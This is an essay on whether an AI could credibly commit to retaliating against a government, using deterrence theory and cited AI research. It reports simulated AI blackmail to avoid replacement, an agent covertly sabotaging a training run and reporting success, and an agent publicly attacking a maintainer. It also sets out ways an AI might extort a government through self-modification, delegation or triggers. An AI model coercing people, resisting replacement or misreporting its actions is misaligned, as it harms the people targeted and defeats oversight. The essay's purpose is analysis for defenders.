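# Could an AI Prove to Governments That It Has Bound Itself to Retaliate? Self-Modification and Disclosed Code as Commitment Devices

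## What a binding threat is and when a government should believe it

A threat is a statement by one party that it will harm another unless it gets what it asks for. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, and once the target has refused, the harm can no longer win the concession. A threatener who considers only future consequences will therefore tend to back down, and a target who can work this out has little reason to give in. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the classic remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is for the threatener to give up the option of backing down and let the target see that it has done so.

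An artificial intelligence (AI) that threatened a government would need to make the threat believable, and it would have some unusual ways to do so. It might retrain itself until it would retaliate even at a loss, then give the government its program files so that experts could confirm the change. In this hypothetical case, the government needs a verifier, a team with technical advisers and tools that judges whether the AI's claim is true. The team could make two serious mistakes. It could advise the government to give in to a bluff, or to defy a threat that the AI would carry out.

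A commitment device is anything that removes or penalises an agent's later option to back down. The stock example, also used in Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, is the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. Other devices leave the option open but penalise it. *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of formal models of conflict, gives Schelling's case of the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Its commitment to defend Eastern Europe was believable because it would have lost a great deal of prestige by retreating.

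Such a device produces binding, which means that the agent is unable, or no longer willing, to back down, whether or not anyone can see it. Credibility is the probability that the threatened party assigns to retaliation if it refuses. A driver playing chicken who throws the steering wheel out unseen is bound but not credible, and crashes without ever having had the advantage. Schelling made the point with two people haggling by letter, in a passage that Baliga and Sjöström quote. Each letter binds its writer on signature but reaches the reader only later, so both may sign before either has read anything and end up holding incompatible positions. A government could be in the same situation if its parliament has already outlawed concessions to extortion by the time the AI binds itself, because neither side could then back down.

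### What an AI could change and what it could show

The systems in question are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how the network responds to its input. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run the network on enormous numbers of examples and adjust the weights slightly each time so that its outputs score better. Source code is the human-readable program that loads and runs the weights and connects the results to tools such as an email account. It does not specify the model's goals, so an inspector who read all of it would learn what the system can access but very little about what it would do with that access.

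Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, changes the model's weights and so its behaviour, but can leave the source code exactly as it was. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant passing up a chance to misbehave. On tests that tempted the model with blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The two sets of transcripts showed the same good conduct but produced rather different dispositions, and it took testing to discover the difference.

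Self-modification means an AI changing its own weights, code or successor. A trained network has no line of text called "goals" to edit, so an AI that claimed to have rewritten its goals would presumably have modified itself in one of these ways.

An AI's weights are also just a file, so anyone who holds the file can copy it exactly, run many copies on different machines, and fine-tune some while leaving the rest unchanged. Unlike a person who swears an oath, an AI may let inspectors examine one copy of itself and then act through another.

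### A threat with numbers

Suppose an AI demands control of a government computing centre and threatens to attack public services if the government refuses. The figures below are invented and their units are arbitrary. Zero is the outcome in which the government refuses and nothing happens.

| Course of events | Government | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government concedes, no harm follows | −20 | +20 |
| Government refuses, AI backs down | 0 | 0 |
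| Government refuses, AI retaliates | −100 | −10 |

Once the government has refused, an unbound AI can retaliate and lose 10 or back down and lose nothing, so it backs down. The government can foresee this. It expects to lose 20 if it concedes and nothing if it refuses, so it refuses. The threat earns the AI nothing, even though the threatened harm is five times what the government would lose by conceding.

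If the AI cannot back down, refusal leads to retaliation. The government then compares a loss of 100 with a loss of 20, and it concedes. The AI gains 20 and avoids the loss of 10 that retaliating would bring. Giving up the option to back down helps the AI only because the government knows it has done so. If the government thinks a bound AI is bluffing and refuses, the AI ends at −10, worse off than if it had made no threat.

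An AI that only pretends to be bound gains 20 if the government believes it and loses nothing if the government does not, because it can still back down. For any given level of belief, pretending does at least as well as binding, and it does better whenever there is some chance that the government will refuse. An announcement of being bound therefore carries almost no information by itself. Baliga and Sjöström report a similar result for military strength. Weak parties gain by exaggerating their strength, so a strong party can obtain a larger share only by accepting some risk of war, and no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when strength is private information. Disclosing code and weights is attractive because it might supply evidence that a bluffer could not produce.

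### When conceding is cheaper

Verification will rarely end in certainty, so the government needs a rule that works with probabilities. Let q be the chance of retaliation after a refusal, L the loss from retaliation and c the cost of conceding. Let r be the chance that the harm comes anyway, despite a concession. Refusing then costs q × L on average, and conceding costs c + r × L. Conceding is the cheaper course when q × L is greater than c + r × L, which rearranges to

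q − r > c / L

In the example c is 20 and L is 100, so the threshold is 0.2.

Whether a government should concede also depends on r, which measures the lack of assurance, or how much the government doubts that conceding will prevent the harm. Suppose the verifier puts q at 0.5. If r is 0.1, the expected loss is 50 from refusing and 30 from conceding, so the government should concede. If r is 0.4, the expected loss from conceding rises to 60, and the government should refuse the same threat. Refusing can be better even when the threat is nearly certain to be carried out. With q at 0.9 and r at 0.8, the expected loss is 90 from refusing and 100 from conceding.

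The rule covers a single encounter, but payment can invite another. Baliga and Sjöström call one form of this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Each payment strengthens the threatening side and so increases the danger. They also report that a series of small deals may be better than fighting if power grows smoothly with wealth and the stronger party can commit for at least short periods. In the example, if the AI made the same demand five times, the government would lose 100 in payments, as much as it would lose from retaliation, and even a fully credible threat would not justify starting to pay. Paying with a computing centre is particularly risky because an AI may be able to use the computing power to become more capable.

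A threat of catastrophic retaliation needs very little credibility to make conceding the better choice. If retaliation would cause a loss of 1,000 and conceding still means a loss of 20, the threshold falls to 0.02. With q at 0.05 and r at 0.01, the expected loss is 50 from refusing and 30 from conceding, even though the government thinks there is a 95% chance that refusing would bring no retaliation.

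This seems to give power to anyone who can describe a large enough disaster. Part of the answer is that q has to include the chance that the AI lacks the means to carry out its threat, so a verifier should test capability as hard as intent. r also matters as much as q. In the case just given, raising r from 0.01 to 0.04 raises the loss from conceding from 30 to 60, and the rule then favors refusing. The verifier would have to tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance with no past cases to count. And c should include whatever encouragement a payment gives to the next threatener, which raises the threshold. The threshold remains low even so, and the rule is most sensitive to error when the stakes are highest.

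### Why AIs and governments may bargain badly

The philosopher Simon Goldstein gives reasons to expect trouble with both probabilities, though he does not put it in those terms. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025), published in *AI and Society*, applies the bargaining model of war to conflicts between humans and AI systems. Two sides dispute a pot of resources of size 1. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If side A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 0.4. Because peace saves what war would destroy, some such split always exists as long as the two sides agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep the deal. In this model, war results from failures of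 those conditions.

An information failure is a disagreement about the odds of winning. Suppose A thinks it would win 80% of the time, while B still thinks the odds are even. A now wants at least 0.64 and B wants at least 0.4, which add up to 1.04, more than the whole pot. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between AIs and humans because scores on capability tests do not translate into chances of victory, there is no record of earlier conflicts, and trained systems can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike their training. AIs and humans may also draw different conclusions from the same data. Both sides have the usual motive to bluff, and bluffs work better when neither side knows much to begin with.

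A trained network's ways of reaching its goals emerge from optimisation rather than from a designer's instructions, so people have little insight into what it would do. Goldstein is concerned that this makes it hard to predict who would win. For a government under threat, the same opacity obscures both what the AI can do and whether it would do it, and q depends on both.

Commitment problems affect r. In these cases, both sides prefer some deal to war, but one cannot trust the other to keep it. Goldstein's main example is a power shift. If an AI will be much stronger later, through more computing power, sudden jumps in ability or work on its own improvement, it will be able to reopen any bargain it makes today. Some bargains would themselves cause the shift, such as one over whether the AI may improve itself or whether humans keep an off-switch. Goldstein adds that the two sides lack the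 shared landmarks, such as borders or the line between soldiers and civilians, that help human enemies limit a war. A side that expects to be weaker later also has a motive to attack now, an option missing from the simple choice between conceding and refusing.

These arguments concern what tends to go wrong, and they give no estimate of how often it does. They are also meant for AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein says strategic models of this kind stop being interesting when the AI is vastly stronger. But the arguments do show how little a successful proof of binding would establish. Even if an AI proved beyond doubt that it will attack if the government refuses its demand, the government still wouldn't know what the AI will do after the government complies, unless the binding covers that too.

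Little research addresses this situation directly. Work on commitment by AI systems mostly concerns commitments between AIs. Leskelä, who wrote her survey at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, says in a footnote that she does not discuss in much detail whether AIs can credibly commit to humans. Some of the research still applies to that case. She suspects that systems built by current methods may stay opaque even to one another, and a human team is unlikely to find them easier to read.

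Leskelä also distinguishes threats from agreements. Both parties to a contract want to verify it, but the target of a threat can refuse to carry out a costly check, in which case the threatener gains nothing by having bound itself. She makes an exception for simple automatic devices. Refusing to check seems sensible for a government when L is 100, but much less so when L is 1,000, because the government might put q above 0.02 without ever opening the files.

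### Evidence from simulated blackmail

Experiments can test whether AI systems would make threats at all. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reports tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an email assistant that could read all of a fictional company's mail and send messages without approval, and nobody told it to threaten anyone. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It learned from the mail that the company was turning away from that goal, that an executive planned to replace it later that day, and that the executive was having an affair.

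In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. GPT-4o did so 15% of the time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did with that prompt. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, given along with two similar prohibitions, lowered Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

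The researchers deliberately made the setting artificial. They closed off the honest routes by implying that colleagues had already tried to change the executive's mind and that the board was out of reach, which left the model with blackmail or failure. They had tuned the prompts to increase misconduct by two Claude models in particular. They also concede that putting the affair and the shutdown side by side may have made the connection unnaturally obvious. In a further experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being evaluated. That gap counts against dismissing the behaviour as play-acting, although the model's stated belief may not have driven its choice.

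In newer runs of the same scenarios, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). The company adds that its auditing cannot yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action. The zeros may not reflect better conduct in general. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases close to the test lowered the test score without improving conduct in other audits, and they say that two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had such training.

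Outside Anthropic, *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the scenarios to 22 models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in 0 to 1% of runs under every instruction tried, while DeepSeek V3.2 reached 100% in the scenario where the model can let an executive die. An earlier study in the same series, *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, raised the misbehavior rate of the small model Ministral 8B from 18% to 68% by adding three permissive lines to its instructions. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, found that tests of this kind no longer showed a difference between their two prompting methods, which suggests that the public scenarios are becoming less useful as a measure.

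Like the replications, a broader test gave divided results. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 35 less contrived workplace scenarios and ran ten models 25 times on each. The misconduct rate ranged from 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was at most 1.3% for every model when the scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor an opening to exploit. Because the measure counts deception, sabotage and other misconduct, it is weaker evidence about coercion than the blackmail test.

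All of this is evidence that models produce threats, but it doesn't show that a model can bind itself. The models in the blackmail simulations had an email account but could not alter their own weights, and the rates count threats that the models sent, not threats they carried out after a refusal. Claude Opus 4 promised the executive that his secret would stay confidential if he cancelled the shutdown, but he would have had only the model's word that it would keep the secret if he complied or reveal it if he refused.

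One real incident comes closer to retaliation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software library maintainer to force him to reverse his rejection of its code contribution. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent had bound itself beforehand. This is a problem for the simple version of the example, in which an unbound AI calculates correctly and always backs down. Actual systems calculate less reliably, so q does not start at zero. The difference may not matter if the threshold is 0.2, but it might if the threshold is 0.02.

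### What the verifier has to find out

An AI that claims to be bound is asking the government to raise q from that low starting point to near 1. Its own report is poor evidence, because an AI can misreport what a training run did. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in an AI laboratory and objected to a planned training run. In one transcript, it secretly planted a file of zeros so that the run would finish normally without making the intended change to the model. The logs looked fine, and it reported success. It interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario, but the researchers had searched for and refined the scenario, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

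For the binding to produce retaliation, the change has to be real, it has to survive until the refusal, and it has to be present in the copy that acts. Suppose the verifier gives each of these a 59% chance and treats them as independent. The product is about 0.205, just over the threshold when L is 100 and r is zero. When L is 1,000, a 28% chance for each is enough. The verifier's task comes down to four questions:

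1. What has changed: the weights, the code, something outside the AI, or nothing at all?
2. Will the change last until the moment of refusal, when the AI would gain by undoing it?
3. Can anyone see the change in the code and weights that the AI discloses?
4. Is the copy under inspection the copy that would act?

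## Identifying what the AI claims to have changed

A verifier cannot check an AI's claim that it has bound itself to retaliate unless the AI says what it has changed. The claim could refer to a new goal, a new way of making decisions, a new decision-maker or a device, and good evidence for one of these may be no evidence for another.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes three options for a defender whose threat fails to convince because everyone thinks him unwilling to carry it out. The defender can hand control of the punishment to vengeful people, to a machine that retaliates automatically, or to a future version of himself whose values he has altered. Another philosopher, David Gauthier, supplied the missing option. He argued that an agent could keep its goals and still carry out a costly threat if it reasoned in the right way about commitments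 it had already made.

| Claim | What does the binding | What could undo it | What a verifier would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goal: the AI now values retaliation for its own sake | Goals that training has put into the weights | Further training, or older goals that outweigh the new one | That the AI would retaliate at a loss after a refusal and hold back after a concession |
| Decision rule: the AI carries out threats because it made them | The way the AI reasons once a threat has failed | A better argument, or an exception the AI finds in its rule | How the AI reasons about failed threats in particular |
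| Delegate: a successor or another system now decides | The delegate's goals and its control over the means of harm | The AI overruling or replacing the delegate | The delegate's goals, and that the AI cannot overrule it |
| Automatic trigger: a simple device will act | The mechanism | A fault, or anyone who can disarm it, including the AI | The trigger condition, the link to the means of harm and every off-switch |

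Recent work on AI uses a similarly broad idea of commitment. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, describes two AIs that can constrain their own future bargaining before they start to bargain. In this model, an AI can commit itself by changing its values, changing its decision theory, or delegating to a successor. But the model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, and a government would have to find out whether either is true.

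Leskelä's taxonomy has separate categories for delegation and automatic mechanisms. Her other main categories mostly concern how to prove a commitment: designs that other AIs can read, a powerful arbitrator that many agents jointly support, and chains of trust between agents that already know each other. The arbitrator is of little use to an extortionist because it depends on voluntary contributions from agents that expect to gain from it, and Leskelä hopes those agents would add rules against using it for extortion.

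### Whether deciding is enough

Perhaps the AI could simply decide to retaliate, without needing to change anything. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rational agent can do this, and the answer affects what a verifier should expect to find.

Kavka imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because a bluff would probably leak. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka drew three paradoxes from this. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. A rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Such an agent may therefore have a duty to corrupt itself, for example by entering a re-education programme that gives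 it worse values.

The moral side of the problem matters less here because Kavka had a virtuous defender in mind, not an AI extorting a government. But *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) shows that the same difficulty arises for an agent that cares only about its own interests. In the puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will reliably detect the intention, and the money will arrive in the morning, hours before the toxin is due to be drunk. The person may then change their mind and keep the money.

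Kavka thought that a rational person could not collect the money, at least without tricks. In his account, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. By the afternoon the money will have arrived or not, so the person will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Someone who sees this at midnight cannot sincerely intend to drink, however much they want to have that intention. The scanner, which plays the verifier's role in this story, works perfectly, but there is no intention to drink for it to detect.

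The puzzle is useful here because of the tricks that the billionaire's contract has to rule out. Without the contract, the person could hire a hitman to kill them if they failed to drink the toxin, or pay a hypnotist to implant the intention to drink it. No such contract stops an AI from using similar methods. Fine-tuning is roughly equivalent to hypnosis, and a delegate or device that the AI cannot call off serves some of the same purpose as the hitman. If Kavka is right, a rational AI that sincerely intends to carry out a pointless act of retaliation must have changed something, and a verifier can look for that change.

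Kavka also pointed out that an agent can bluff while trying to change itself, and rely on the bluff if the attempt fails. A genuine record of a training run aimed at producing vengefulness would therefore show that the AI had tried to bind itself, but not that it had succeeded.

### A rule for carrying out threats

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives the opposite answer to the toxin puzzle, arguing that a rational person can intend to drink the toxin and should then drink it. He compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking brings a million dollars and a day of illness, which is better than getting nothing. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, but nobody can choose that combination, because someone who plans to back out does not have the intention. So the best course a person can choose includes drinking, and Gauthier holds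 that this is a good enough reason to drink when the time comes.

A similar argument seems to work for threats, and Gauthier defended it in 1984. In the earlier example, the AI gains 20 from a concession and loses 10 by retaliating. If p is the chance that the government concedes to a sincere threat, the threat's expected value is 20p − 10(1 − p), or 30p − 10, which is positive when p is above one third. On Gauthier's 1984 view, an AI that reasonably put p at a half would be rational to make the threat. It would also be rational to retaliate if the government refused, because it had allowed for a refusal when it decided to make the threat.

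By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about this. Someone who has to keep a promise has usually already received the benefit, like the million dollars in the bank, but someone who has to carry out a threat has received nothing, because the threat has failed. A commitment passes his revised test if carrying it out leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one. Drinking the toxin passes, but the AI's retaliation fails because it would leave the AI at −10, when making no threat would have left it at 0.

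This difference affects how a verifier could test the decision-rule claim. Suppose the AI reliably keeps costly promises in experiments, even after it has received everything it was promised in return. On Gauthier's revised account, a rational agent would do the same but would not carry out an isolated threat. The tests would therefore have to put the AI in situations where its own threats have already failed.

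Policies are an exception. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on a particular occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. In the running example, an AI that won four concessions and then retaliated once would be 70 ahead (four gains of 20, minus 10). Under this rule, having many targets rather than one gives an AI an extra reason to carry out a failed threat, so a verifier should find out whether the AI is threatening anyone else, or expects to.

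Even a policy cannot support what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. Suppose retaliation would lead the government to destroy the AI, a loss to the AI of 500. The AI would need more than 25 successful threats to come out ahead. This is some reassurance to a government facing catastrophic harm, because the worst attacks are likely to provoke the harshest response. But it may not be enough, because the threshold for conceding was only 0.02 when the loss was 1,000.

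Other philosophers denied that if an intention is rational, acting on it must be too. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), a reply to Gauthier's 1984 argument, David Lewis argued that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Parfit (2001) argued similarly that it may be rational to acquire a disposition, such as one to ignore threats, but irrational to act on it when the result is plainly disastrous. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if some prior commitment guaranteed that the threats would be carried out.

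I think Lewis and Parfit have the stronger argument about rationality, but a government could not safely rely on it, because this particular AI might reason after a refusal as Gauthier did in 1984, whether or not he was right. DiGiovanni mentions updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance. He treats a resolution to decide that way as a commitment in itself. An AI trained to reason like this might carry out threats without any specific desire for revenge.

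The weak point of the decision-rule claim is that an AI persuaded by an argument to adopt a rule could later be persuaded to abandon it. Gauthier defended the rationality of deterrence in print more than once, then found an argument that persuaded him otherwise. The AI would also have a strong motive to look for an exception once the government had refused. A verifier would want to know whether the AI would keep the rule after hearing the best counterarguments.

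### Coming to value retaliation

The changed-goal claim avoids this difficulty. An AI that wants to retaliate doesn't need an argument for honouring its threats.

The best-known example of someone deliberately altering his own mind under threat is in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). A robber demands that a man open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one. The police are fifteen minutes away. Giving up the gold inside might not save anyone, because the robber would have a reason to kill the witnesses. The man takes a drug that temporarily makes him thoroughly irrational. He says he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber's best option is to flee.

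Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, although what the man does under the drug remains irrational. Gauthier objects to any theory of rationality under which people should stop following it, and prefers to revise the theory. I think Parfit's case is convincing in itself, but it fits a threatening AI rather badly. The man under the drug is resisting a threat, and he only has to stop responding sensibly. The robber can also see that something has happened to the man. An AI that meant to retaliate would have to remain competent enough to carry out an attack, stop caring about the consequences for itself, and still hold back if the government complied. General irrationality might raise q, the chance of retaliation after a refusal, but it would also raise r, the chance of an attack after compliance, and a government has little reason to give in to an AI that might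 attack anyway.

Anger is closer to what the AI would need, because it has a target and a cause. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explains emotions such as anger and guilt as commitment devices. In one of his examples, Smith covets Jones's $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it, taking him to court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so a Jones who cared only about money would let the matter drop, and Smith could steal the briefcase safely. But if Smith knows that Jones would be outraged enough to prosecute anyway, he won't steal it, and Jones won't lose the $300.

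This works only if other people can tell who has the temper. Frank thought they partly can, because feelings show in the face and voice in ways that most people find hard to produce at will. The signals are imperfect, so some people can fake them. An AI's displays of anger are much weaker evidence. A language model can write a furious message as easily as a polite one, and its tone isn't tied to what it would do after a refusal the way a person's involuntary expressions are tied to their mood. A verifier would need another sign that is hard to fake, and the obvious place to look is inside the network.

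Lewis argued in a footnote that implanting an intention in oneself requires implanting something that motivates the act, which would be a desire. Acting on that desire would be rational in a minimal sense, because it satisfies one of the agent's desires. But if the new desire does not fit with the agent's other desires, acting on it does not serve the agent's desires as a whole. A verifier therefore needs to find more than a desire to retaliate, because an AI might well have acquired one and still be moved more strongly by everything else it wants, including its own survival.

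### Why an AI might refuse to change its goals

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) makes the well-known argument that a sufficiently capable system with goals would usually try to preserve them rather than adopt new ones. The system would judge any change by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would probably do less to achieve them. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books would resist becoming one that enjoys burning them.

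*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes mathematically when an agent has an incentive to change its own goal. An agent that judges outcomes by whatever goal it will hold later has an incentive to adopt one that is trivially easy to satisfy. An agent that judges outcomes by its present goal, and foresees that its later self will act on the new one, has no incentive to make a change that matters. The proofs assume that the rest of the world does not react to the modification.

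An AI that changes its goal to make a threat does so because it expects the government to notice the change and give in. Omohundro listed this as an exception to goal preservation. He wrote that an agent might add a desire for revenge, even revenge that harms its other goals, if it could convince an opponent that the desire was there. So the goal-preservation argument implies that the AI would accept the change only if it expected the threat to serve its current goals well enough. It doesn't show that the AI's claim to have changed its goal is false.

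The condition is easy to write down for the running example. Let p be the chance that the government concedes if the AI really binds itself, and b the chance that it concedes if the AI only bluffs. Binding is worth 30p − 10 by the AI's present goals, and bluffing is worth 20b. The AI should bind itself only when

30p − 10 > 20b

When p and b are equal, binding never does better than pretending, as shown earlier. If inspection exposes every bluff, b is 0 and binding does better once p is above one third. If a quarter of bluffs succeed, p has to be above one half.

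The better a government's verifier is known to be at telling real binding from pretence, the more reason an AI has to actually bind itself. A government that could build a perfect verifier might therefore prefer not to advertise it to AIs that have not yet made a threat.

The inequality also ignores that the new goal would remain after the dispute ended and might lead the AI to do things that conflict with its old goals. A careful AI would therefore prefer a narrow goal of retaliating against this government, over this demand, for a limited time. A claim to have acquired a general love of destruction should raise more doubt than a claim to a specific grudge, unless the AI was careless or lacked the skill to make a precise change. The AI would also want to be able to reverse the change afterwards, which is a reason to doubt that the binding would last until it is needed.

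This argument assumes that the AI has stable goals and calculates how to achieve them. Systems trained by current methods may only loosely fit this description, as the mixed results of the blackmail experiments suggest. Such a system might alter itself for bad reasons or have no settled goals to protect. The argument is a reason for a verifier to ask what the AI expected to gain, but it is not enough on its own to rule out a claim.

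### Handing the decision to a delegate

An AI that doesn't want to change itself could give the decision to something else. Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal appoints an agent whose incentives differ from its own because the difference improves the principal's bargaining position. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) developed the standard models of this, using firms and their managers.

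Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 15 minus the total number of units they make, and each unit costs 3 to produce. If both firms maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Suppose instead that one owner hires a manager whose pay depends on sales revenue alone. This manager ignores the cost of production and so makes more units. The rival knows about the contract, expects the extra units to lower the price, and cuts its own output. The manager makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The rival's profit falls to 9, while the owner earns 18, which is 2 more than when both firms maximised profit.

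The gain disappears if the rival doesn't know about the contract. The rival keeps making 4 units, the manager makes 5.5, and the owner earns only 13.75, less than without the manager. If the rival has seen the contract and irrevocably cut its output to 3, the owner could earn 20.25 by secretly dropping the contract and making 4.5 units. So the rival has good reason to doubt any contract that the owner can change in private.

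An AI could use the same method by training a successor that cares about punishing refusals and leaving the decision to it. But as Leskelä points out, following work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, a delegate's incentives must themselves be credible. If the successor is as complex as the AI that trained it, its goals are no easier to read, so the verifier still has the original problem. Delegation also adds a second problem, because the AI might still be able to overrule the successor, replace it or cut off its access to the tools it needs.

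As a partial remedy, Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single bargaining situation while observers watch the training. A small system with one job might be much easier to understand than the original AI. She doubts that the job can be kept so separate, since carrying out the outcome would presumably require a more capable agent. Her doubt seems right for most threats against a government. A delegate that could only order retaliation would depend on another system to plan and carry out the attack, and that system might refuse or obey the original AI instead.

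Delegation does give the verifier one advantage. A successor that controls nothing cannot bind anyone, however strongly it is disposed to retaliate, so it has to be given control over passwords, machines, money or another system. Those transfers may leave traces outside either network.

### Automatic triggers

A device that responds to a simple condition is the easiest commitment to understand, because nobody has to work out what it values. The closest historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Leskelä describes controls that sensor readings alone could trigger. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a larger role for people. The leadership would activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a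 bunker would decide whether to launch command rockets, which would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. The system could not have deterred an opponent who had never heard of it, but it may have served to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. Nicholas Thompson reported in *Wired* in 2009 that this was also one of its purposes, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait out a doubtful warning. An AI would have to disclose its trigger to gain anything from it, but disclosure would give the government a chance to disarm it.

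Simple devices are also prone to error. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, which was separate from Perimeter, reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. If the warning had automatically triggered a launch order, his judgment could not have prevented it.

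False alarms weaken a government's case for conceding, even though they put it in more danger. Let f be the chance that the device goes off by mistake whatever the government does, and suppose that it otherwise works as described. Harm is certain after a refusal, so q is 1. Harm still comes with probability f after a concession, so r is f. Under the rule from the earlier example, the government should concede when q − r, which here equals 1 − f, is above 0.2. If the device has a 10% chance of misfiring, q − r is 0.9 and the case for conceding is strong. If the chance is 85%, q − r is only 0.15, and the government would do better to spend its money and effort on disarming the device.

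A device must also recognise a concession. Detecting an explosion is fairly simple, but it is harder to confirm that a government has handed over a computing centre and left no hidden controls in place. The AI could judge compliance itself and reset the device, but it would then regain the choice of whether to carry out the threat. A verifier should therefore look for any route by which the AI can send a signal to the trigger, because the AI could use such a route to back down and possibly to attack after a concession.

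### Commitments that cover only part of the decision

In DiGiovanni's model, agents can make partial commitments early and fill in the details later, for instance by handing decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. The four kinds of claim can then overlap. For example, a successor with a changed goal might control an automatic trigger, and the verifier would have to check both and the connection between them. Leskelä warns that even an AI that has made itself fully readable could have changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

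DiGiovanni also mentions software that keeps a basic commitment separate from the conditions under which the AI would renegotiate it. The verifier needs to see those conditions too. Suppose the AI is bound to retaliate if the government refuses outright, but would accept half of the computing centre. If the government loses 10 by giving up half the centre, instead of 20 for all of it, the threshold for conceding drops from 0.2 to 0.1. If the verifier found the commitment but missed the conditions, the government would think it had to choose between giving up the whole centre and refusing, when it could have settled for half.

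## Checking whether a rewritten goal would last

An AI that says it now values retaliation for its own sake is claiming that training changed its weights to give it that goal. The verifier has to judge whether training could have done this without changing much else, and whether anything could remove the goal before the AI has to act on it.

### What rewriting a goal involves

Since the goal isn't written in any line of code, the AI would have to change it by collecting or writing training examples of the behaviour it wants and fine-tuning itself on them. It would then need to test the result, because the examples determine only what the model does in similar cases. Finally, it would have to replace every running copy, because any it missed would still use the old weights.

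Existing systems have carried out parts of this. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training data. The model reads a passage, lists statements that follow from it, trains on the list, and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer training loop rewards lists that lead to better answers. The model used, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any of this training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Training on its own lists raised the score to 39.7%, or 47.0% once the outer loop had taught it to write better lists. Lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

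The researchers supplied the questions, so they decided what counted as a good change. An AI that wanted to install a goal would need an equivalent test that could distinguish a model that would retaliate from one that only talks about retaliating. Such a test is much harder to write than a reading quiz, and the verifier needs it too.

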